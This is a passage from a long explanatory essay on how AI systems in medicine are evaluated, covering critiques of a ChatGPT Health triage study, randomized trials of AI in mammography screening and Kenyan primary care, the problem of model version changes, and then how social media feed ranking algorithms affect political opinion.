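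The 16 conditions also make the test look larger than it was. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the test did not amount to 960 separate challenges if the variations barely affected the product's answers. The asthma rate mostly measures how the product responded to one patient, presented 32 times with small changes.

### Changing the answer format

Each test message also told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided, choose one letter, state its confidence as a percentage, and choose even if it would normally ask for more details. The same reviewer thought real patients would not write like this and suggested letting the model answer freely. In their published reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues said they had not tested any other wording. They defended the fixed format as reproducible and argued that the model would probably do worse with real users, who would give less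 complete information.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so all their experiments used other models.

Their first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios, which LLMs had written under a physician's direction, and compared the exam-style format with ordinary messages from patients. The models' average accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with ordinary messages and free answers. The difference was much larger in an experiment with the asthma scenario that kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but did so all 25 times when it could answer in its own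 words. With the same change, GPT-5.2 went from recommending it 4 times to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

These results suggested that the exam format had created the failures, but the first study had changed several things at once and had not used the original cases. The second study took one standard version of each of Ramaswamy's 60 vignettes and gave it to six models. The team also rewrote each vignette in a patient's language without adding or removing facts, and a second physician checked the rewrites. Each wording was then combined with two kinds of answer:

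| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original exam format | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's language | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

In the second study, the models did slightly worse overall with the more natural format and much worse on the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They withdrew the general form of that claim after these results.

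The free-text answers help explain the reversal. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically said that the patient probably had ketoacidosis and should check glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day. They added that the patient should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the answers, converting each into a letter. The scale had no option between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("now"), and the judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. They often chose C, which counted as under-triage. When the six models received the same message and had to reply with a letter, they chose D every time.

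The conversion was also unreliable. Of six free-text answers to the original wording of this case, one LLM judge read one as recommending the emergency department, and the other read five that way. When the physician reviewed a sample of difficult answers, most of the remaining disagreement was with the benchmark's answer key rather than with the judges' reading of the advice. The physician also disputed that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

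This does not prove that the models gave equally safe advice in both formats. The letters and the free-text answers came from separate runs, so a model may have changed its recommendation as well as how it expressed it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this. About 60% of the free-text answers also depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could reply.

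The 17% for other models also can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the second study used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On those four variants, ChatGPT Health had made one error, a rate of 25%. Even that rate depends heavily on which variants were used, because ChatGPT Health had chosen the right answer for the standard variant of the asthma case without test results but the wrong one for the other 15.

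### Calibrating the test

Nobody has a theory that predicts how an LLM's medical advice will change when it must answer by choosing a letter. The effect also depends on the model, since the format that reversed Gemini's answers about asthma made no difference to Claude's. Researchers therefore have to check each test by experiment, varying the wording, the form of the answer and the scoring method to see whether the result holds.

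The answer key needs checking too. Ramaswamy's three physicians, who worked from the same guidelines, agreed closely with one another. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement among 50 clinicians who rated 112 psychiatric vignettes on a similar four-level scale. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time. If doctors disagree this often, some of the answers marked as errors in a triage test will be matters of opinion.

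Besides a model's sensitivity to format, a low score may also reflect how it weighs different mistakes. A decision about triage combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about which mistake is worse. Suppose a patient needs emergency care with probability p, and missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. The expected harm is then p × r for staying at home and 1 − p for going to hospital, so going is better when p is greater than 1/(1 + r). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and about 9% if a missed emergency is ten times as bad, so two doctors, or two chatbots, can agree on the risk and still give different advice.

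Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for a probability and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They used Ramaswamy's vignettes and included GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health at the time. The models' probabilities ranked emergencies above other cases very well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without raising more false alarms. Much of the under-triage may therefore have come from too high a threshold for recommending emergency care, which a sentence of instructions could lower.

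This explanation is incomplete, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict, even at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues could not investigate further because the version Ramaswamy's team had tested was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed its instructions. Yamin's team also found that default thresholds vary widely between models, and even between settings of the same model. Post-training leaves a model with a default threshold, but neither the developer nor the patient can tell from that training what it is.

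### Does the safety concern survive?

The 52% figure comes from two medical conditions, in one product, with one form of question, so it is not a sound estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, also did better on the same cases. In tests by Yamin and colleagues, they caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies without special instructions, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. But these percentages come from the same four emergency vignettes, so they are no more general than the 52% figure.

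The psychiatric test covered many more emergencies, and its results were mostly reassuring about under-triage. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots, nearly all released between March 2025 and March 2026. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. Of all their errors, 97% overstated the urgency. This is the safer mistake for an individual, but it could fill emergency departments with people who do not need them. The chatbots also had more information than they would usually get in ordinary use, because each message contained all the relevant facts and the typical one was more than 560 words long.

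Another of Ramaswamy's findings does not depend on the four emergency vignettes. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show an alert directing people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. In one case, a patient described suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The alert appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them, though the results should have made no difference. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". In the full data, alerts appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had identified a method, in 23 of 96 when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and in 2 of 32 when the thoughts were passive. The alerts were more unreliable than inverted, which is still a serious fault in a safety feature.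 Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the alerts, so their reply does not address this problem.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection" of the product's "performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release. The objection about conversation is reasonable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make it too, and they consider a test with several turns and scripted patient answers the most important missing experiment. But Bean's participants could hold conversations as long as they liked, and they still did much worse than the models did alone. OpenAI would therefore have to show, in tests with people, that conversation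 corrects the errors of a single answer.

Whether a chatbot is safe also depends on what people would do without it. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites four studies in which laypeople judged urgency correctly between 47% and 62% of the time. In Bean's experiment, people tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was whether or not they used an LLM, with no significant difference between the groups. This result isn't evidence that chatbots made people less safe, but it also doesn't show the benefit that might be expected from the models' knowledge.

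The newest evidence does not settle whether this has changed. In June 2026, OpenAI said that the model it offers free users had become about as good on health questions as its most advanced models (Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, 2026). The company based this on its own health evaluations, and Bean's results are a reason not to treat such scores as evidence about users. In July, it announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). More complete records could mean that users have less to remember to mention, but they would not help users judge the answer.

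No one appears to have repeated Bean's experiment with models from late 2026. The closest recent work is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. It compared a basic chatbot with two versions of one designed to prepare people for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the conversations with the specialised versions as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and their users were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. The study did not test whether users could recognise an emergency, and their confidence is poor evidence that they could.

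## Can clinical trials make up for not knowing how a system works?

Bean and colleagues measured what people did with a chatbot's advice, but their participants were imagining they were ill. In a clinical trial, researchers give a treatment to some real patients and not to others, then compare what happens to them. If the researchers assign patients at random, the groups should differ only by chance in other respects, so a large enough difference in their health is evidence that the treatment caused it. Researchers can run such a trial without knowing how the treatment works, so trials are an attractive way to test systems that nobody can explain.

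### London's case for accuracy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. London thought the common expectation that experts justify their advice from an understanding of causes was fair for structural engineers, who can calculate whether a bridge will bear its load, but not for doctors, because medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete. One of his examples was aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Researchers discovered only in the 1970s that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Patients already had good reason to take it before then, because it relieved their pain.

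London also described cases in which a convincing theory did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. London reasoned that if careful tests are more reliable than explanations, then choosing a less accurate model because people can follow its reasoning puts patients at risk. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's conclusion that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

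Hatherley and colleagues disagree, for two main reasons. Doctors may ignore a system they can't understand, in which case its accuracy helps nobody. A more accurate diagnosis also doesn't automatically make a patient healthier, because that depends on what doctors and patients do with the diagnosis. A model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they don't.

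These are good objections to choosing a model by its test score, but they are weaker against London's full proposal, which asked for trials that compare AI with standard care and measure outcomes important to patients. Such a trial tests the system as doctors actually use it, so if they ignore it, the trial will show no benefit. London also wanted hospitals to use each system only for the tasks on which researchers had tested it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

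The comparison with aspirin depends on three conditions, and AI can fail to meet any of them. A trial of aspirin helps predict whether the drug will help the next patient because the next tablet contains the same substance, the patient's body works much like the bodies of the people in the trial, and the researchers measured what patients wanted from the drug, which was less pain.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

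Some of the best evidence for London's view comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a method that used Transpara, a commercial AI system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two methods. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

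Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the highest-risk examinations, and one read the others. The radiologists could also use the system to help find suspicious areas. This reduced their reading workload by 44%, according to *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026), an article by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not noticeably increase false alarms.

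The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so they are a better test of whether screening helps. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which is 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI was not more than 20% worse, and AI met that standard. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction", which is stronger than the evidence allows.

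The numbers of cancers in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* help explain how the share found at screening could rise so clearly when the rate of interval cancers did not clearly fall:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

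Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with 93 interval cancers, like the other group, the AI group would have had 78.4% of its cancers found at screening. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding cancers that would not otherwise have appeared during the trial. Some of them would probably have caused symptoms later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating those women would do only harm. Finding such harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised this concern when the trial's interim results came out.

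The final results for dangerous cancers are encouraging. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these figures only descriptively. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died. It still gives a health service short of radiologists a good reason to use the system, since the radiologists did much less reading without a large increase in interval cancers. Establishing this did not require knowing how Transpara calculates its scores.

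### AI Consult and surrogate outcomes

The share of cancers found at screening is a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the result people care about. Researchers use surrogates because they are quicker and cheaper to measure than deaths or recoveries. Two studies of the same AI tool in Kenya show what can go wrong.

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means it has found no problem, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern, and a red alert marks a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but may disregard it.

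*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, or about one avoided in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda's staff called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

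A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made patients' health its main outcome. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

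These percentages make the tool look slightly harmful, but the main statistical analysis suggests a slight benefit. The two groups of clinicians were unevenly spread over the 16 clinics, so differences between clinics can distort the totals. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimated that the true effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial makes it unlikely that the tool halves treatment failures, the effect the team had planned to detect, but a smaller benefit is still possible.

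Both studies assigned clinicians at random, so they differ mainly in what they measured. In the 2026 trial, as in the earlier study, AI improved the records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. However, patients' health did not clearly improve.

One reason is that most of these patients would have recovered anyway. About 98% had no treatment failure even without AI, so many of the mistakes reviewers found in the records must have made no difference within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, one of the researchers makes a similar point about common illnesses that get better by themselves. Two weeks may also be too short to see the benefit of some diagnoses. In one of OpenAI's examples, the tool detected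 that a patient being treated for a throat infection also had anaemia, and treating the anaemia could help the patient later.

Another possible reason is that AI Consult works directly on the record, which was all the reviewers could see. If an alert prompts a clinician to write down a question that the patient has already answered, the record improves but the care stays the same. During the first study, Penda encouraged clinicians to resolve red alerts and told them how they compared with their colleagues. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group. Clinicians resolve an alert by changing what they have entered. Some of these changes must have improved care, such as removing an unnecessary antibiotic, but we can't tell how many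 from the share of resolved alerts. The measured effect also depended on who rated the visits. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate them, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with AI, while physicians found 13% fewer.

Clinicians also often disregarded good advice. In the 2026 trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. Hatherley and colleagues had predicted this gap between accuracy and benefit. A more understandable system may not close it, because Penda had designed AI Consult to give a reason with each alert.

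A surrogate can still be useful if earlier trials have shown that changing it also changes the outcome. Doctors accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug will prevent strokes because many trials have measured both. No comparable series of trials links fewer errors in clinical records to better health. So although the 2025 result was a good reason to run the 2026 trial, it was a poor basis for predicting what that trial would find.

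### How much harm could the trial have missed?

Agweyu and colleagues also describe the tool as safe. There were 33 serious adverse events during the study (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and independent reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of them.

A simple calculation shows how much reassurance a count of zero can give. If a treatment seriously harms a proportion p of patients, the probability that none of n patients comes to harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm is the one that makes this probability 5%:

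(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If none of n patients has a harmful event, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when the rate p is small.

The AI group had 4,693 patients, so the limit is 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,560. Penda's clinics receive nearly half a million visits a year. If all of them were like the visits in the trial, a rate just below this limit would mean about 320 patients seriously harmed each year. Nothing in the trial suggests that this is happening, but the trial was too small to rule it out. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no such event.

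Even the limit of 1 in 1,560 is too optimistic, because the rule assumes that each patient is a separate test of the tool. The team randomized clinicians, partly because a clinician can't easily forget what the tool taught them when they see the next patient. Patients of the same clinician are therefore affected by the same habits. If one clinician accepts bad advice without checking it, several patients may be harmed, and the patients of more careful clinicians won't reveal the danger.

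Statisticians allow for such grouping with a number called the design effect. The team planned the trial assuming a design effect of 1.5, so its 4,693 patients provide only as much information as about 3,130 independent ones (4,693/1.5). The limit then rises to about 1 in 1,040. That assumption was for treatment failures in general, and rare harms could be more concentrated. In the extreme case, where harm depends entirely on a clinician's habits, the effective sample size is the 52 clinicians in the AI group. Almost 6% of all clinicians could then have the dangerous habit without any of them being in the trial.

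The calculation also depends on reviewers recognizing harm. If the tool recommended the wrong drug, the error is fairly easy to trace. It is much harder to tell whether a clinician missed a diagnosis because a green tick was falsely reassuring, since clinicians without AI miss diagnoses too. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what caused each event. Among the patients in the main analysis, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other died or were hospitalized. The confidence interval for the odds runs from 70% lower with AI to 94% higher. The team would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events, and it decided not to extend the trial. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

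Drug trials have the same weakness, and some rare side effects appear only after a drug has been on the market for years. Doctors can combine reports from those years because the drug has not changed.

### Different patients

Trial results are also harder to apply to new patients when the treatment is AI. Researchers testing a drug must consider differences in patients' ages, other illnesses and other medicines. Those testing AI must also consider differences in the scanner, the way staff keep records and the work that the system replaces. External validation has shown that a model can perform much worse at a different hospital.

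MASAI tested one AI system in one country, with one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, as a Spanish radiologist told Science Media Centre Spain. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader for the system to replace. American clinics also screen women every year and often use three-dimensional images. ScreenPoint Medical would benefit if the trial's results were taken to apply widely, but it acknowledges these differences and says more direct research in the US is necessary. PRISM, an American trial of Transpara, will test whether the system helps radiologists find cancer and reduces unnecessary recalls.

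A large study beforehand doesn't remove the need to check locally. Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. Although these sites were in the same country's health service, the new data differed enough that the researchers had to adjust the score at which the system would flag a mammogram. This adjustment can correct scores that have all become too high or too low, but not a system that has started to rank healthy women above women with cancer.

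The Kenyan results may not apply elsewhere either. Penda is a private network of urban clinics that already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good in clinics where care is worse. This is plausible, but those clinics may also be less able to act on its advice, and the trial included none of them.

### Different versions

Trials depend on the treatment staying the same, and this is the condition that AI most often fails to meet. A trial's result is evidence about the version the researchers tested. The MASAI trial used Transpara 1.7, but when its final results appeared in January 2026, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year.

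In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an old and a new version of the model on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The new version was better by the usual measure, giving the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one. But the radiologists had found these cancers without AI. A system has the most to add on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and there the new version did not improve on the old one. It gave a score of 10 to 89 of the 200 interval cancers, while the old version gave that score to 90.

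Although those totals are nearly equal, many individual women's scores changed. Only 66 of the interval cancers got a 10 from both versions. Another 24 lost their top score in the update, and 23 gained one. In MASAI, two radiologists read images that scored 10, so under the same rules the update would have changed how many radiologists read each of these 47 women's mammograms. The new version also gave a 10 to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled but who did not have cancer, up from 774. Version 2.1 might still do better than version 1.7 in a trial like MASAI, but nobody can tell from the scores alone, because the result also depends on how radiologists respond to them.

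With AI Consult, it is unclear even what the treatment was. OpenAI says that the 2025 study used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues name a release from May 2025, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April, so that release can't have been used for everyone in the trial. The model is also only one part of the tool. During the first month of the 2025 study, Penda changed the instructions to the model, the thresholds for alerts and the software that delivered them. Later in that study, Penda coached clinicians to use the tool, while the 2026 trial added no incentives to use it. If the tool had worked better in one study than the other, it would have been hard to tell which of these differences was responsible.

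A clinic could avoid the problem by keeping the version that researchers tested, if the supplier allows it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers, according to its article *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, withdrew two 2024 releases of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March, according to an answer on its support site, Microsoft Learn. The journal accepted the Kenyan trial on 2 June. Penda got the model directly from OpenAI, so it may not have lost access, but a hospital that read the paper and wanted the same tool would have had to choose between an ageing model and an untested replacement.

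Many people would choose the replacement, since newer models are usually better. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and have better safety filters, and they call their own result a "temporal benchmark". It would be reasonable to guess that a new model will be at least as accurate on average as the one in an old trial, but the Kenyan trial showed that accuracy may reveal little about patients' health. A better model could also lead clinicians to check its advice less carefully, so that its remaining errors do more damage.

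Health services can shorten the delay by making trials part of ordinary updates. Penda introduced AI Consult by giving it to a random half of its clinicians, and it could do the same with each major new version. The 2026 trial enrolled its patients in less than three months. Such trials would still be too small to detect rare harms, and if a supplier updated its model every few weeks, new versions would arrive before a trial ended. Regulators have begun to approve plans for model changes before the changes are made, so it is important to know which changes are large enough to need a new trial.

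### What knowledge of the mechanism would add

Drug makers have a good answer to the version problem. A company selling a generic copy of an approved drug doesn't usually have to repeat the large trials. It shows that its tablets contain the same active substance and deliver about the same amount to the blood at about the same rate. Regulators accept this because they know that the drug works through that substance, even if they don't know what it does in the body. This limited knowledge of the mechanism is enough for them to apply the original trial results to the generic.

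Nobody knows how to tell, without a new trial, whether a trial's results still hold for an updated neural network. Two versions may share a name, a design and a test score and still behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining a kidney model changed many of its decisions. If developers knew which internal steps were responsible for a model's success in a trial, they could check whether an update had preserved those steps, and run new trials only when it had changed something important.

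Such knowledge would also help with new patients. If Transpara's scores depend on the shape of a tumour, they should carry over to another manufacturer's mammography machine more easily than if they depend on how one machine processes its images. A hospital that knew which was true would know what to check before buying the system. Similarly, because prostaglandins also help protect the stomach lining, the discovery of how aspirin relieves pain explained why it can cause ulcers and which patients should be careful with it.

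The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk shows the strength and limits of London's position. These patients were less likely to die because hospitals gave them intensive care. London pointed out that the model therefore correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. London proposed using models only for tasks on which they have been tested. But a trial of using this model to decide who needs intensive care could have revealed the problem only by giving asthma patients less care than they needed. Researchers who could see what the model had learned about asthma would not have needed that trial.

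An explanation of the mechanism can also be wrong, as the theory behind radical mastectomy was. Before trusting an appealing explanation of a neural network, researchers would have to test whether it correctly predicts what happens under new conditions. Until an explanation passes that test, a hospital that changes the model, the scanner or the type of patient has to measure the results again, because the earlier trial is only evidence about a similar system.

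## How do feed ranking algorithms change political opinion?

A social platform can change how it ranks posts for millions of people without first running anything like a clinical trial. The best evidence on the political effects comes from a few field experiments in which researchers changed real users' feeds and then asked about their opinions. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments changed the feeds in different ways.

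### From candidate posts to a feed

A feed ranking algorithm chooses and orders the posts each user sees. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes how its "For You" feed works in the notes to its published code. The system first collects candidate posts, some of them from accounts the user follows. A neural network finds others by turning the user's past behaviour and each available post into lists of numbers, then picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

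For each remaining post, another neural network predicts how likely this user is to react in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

The system puts posts with higher scores nearer the top, after some adjustments. For example, it lowers the scores of an author's additional posts so that one account doesn't fill the feed.

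X published its current weights in August 2026. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Reporting a post had a weight of −234, but the system multiplies this by the probability of a report, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like.

Suppose the system has three candidate posts for one user and considers only likes, reposts and replies. The probabilities here are invented, but the weights in the first score are X's:

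| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.135 (third) | 0.115 (first) |
| News report on the city budget | 10% | 4% | 1.2% | 0.150 (second) | 0.102 (second) |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 6% | 2% | 3% | 0.200 (first) | 0.080 (third) |

With X's weights, the insult scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.200 and comes first. Lowering the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 reverses the whole order. The engineer who makes this change may be thinking about conversations in general rather than politics. Small differences in the predictions can also change the order. If the network also predicted a 0.03% chance that the insult would be reported, the weight of −234 for a report would lower its score by 0.07, and the insult would drop from first place to last even with the original weights.

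The objective of such a system is engagement, which means getting people to react to posts and keep using the platform. Nothing in the formula refers to a party or an opinion. Its political effect depends on which posts people react to, and therefore on who posts and who reads. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi points out that the same kind of ranking could favour a different political side in another country. The hospital risk score that predicted costs instead of illness had a similar weakness.

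### What published code leaves out

Twitter published source code for its ranking system on 31 March 2023, a few months before researchers began the most informative experiment on its feed. The experiment was still needed because outsiders couldn't run the system to see which posts it would promote. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the code specified how to train the ranking models, but Twitter did not release the trained models or the records of users' behaviour because releasing them would have violated users' privacy.

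Narayanan thought the data mattered much more than the code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two models trained with the same algorithm on different data. The weights were not in the code either, and Twitter had to publish them separately. They showed what the company valued. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author then answered counted as much as 75 retweets.

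The code also showed that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Their posts did not necessarily reach two to four times as many people, because a higher score puts a post in front of more users, whose reactions affect later predictions and therefore who sees the post next. Narayanan concluded that only Twitter could know the size of the effect, and only if it had run an experiment.

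X has since released much more, though not steadily. In January 2026, it published code for a new system built around a neural network similar to Grok, the LLM made by its sister company xAI. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), this time X left out the trained model, the training data and, "for security reasons", the weights. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release gave the false impression that outsiders could use it to audit the system. In May, X added a small trained model that people could run themselves.

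In July, Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish the entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that earlier promises of transparency had fallen short. The August release was an improvement because it included the weights, the filters that limit a post's visibility, and the code X uses to train its ranking model, with synthetic data and smaller configurations for experiments. X also began testing a tool that tells some users whether their posts or account have labels that might limit their reach.

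Researchers can now study X's priorities directly, but they cannot tell from synthetic data what the real model has learned from its users. The published weights may also go out of date quickly. In October, Musk announced two further changes to how X recommends posts, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

Even a perfect copy of the ranking system, with all its parameters and data, would only show which posts people see. Researchers have to study the people themselves to find out how those posts affect their opinions.

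### Switching the ranked feed off

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to run a set of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds of a sample of consenting users with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

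Related experiments also found no change in attitudes. One reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and another removed reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's summary of the project, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, suggested that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

This was a reasonable reading, but the experiments only tested what happens when people who already have a ranked feed lose it for a few months. If the feed had changed their opinions years earlier, and those opinions lasted, removing it would not reveal that. To test whether starting to use a ranked feed changes opinions, researchers needed people who were not already using one.

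### Switching it on

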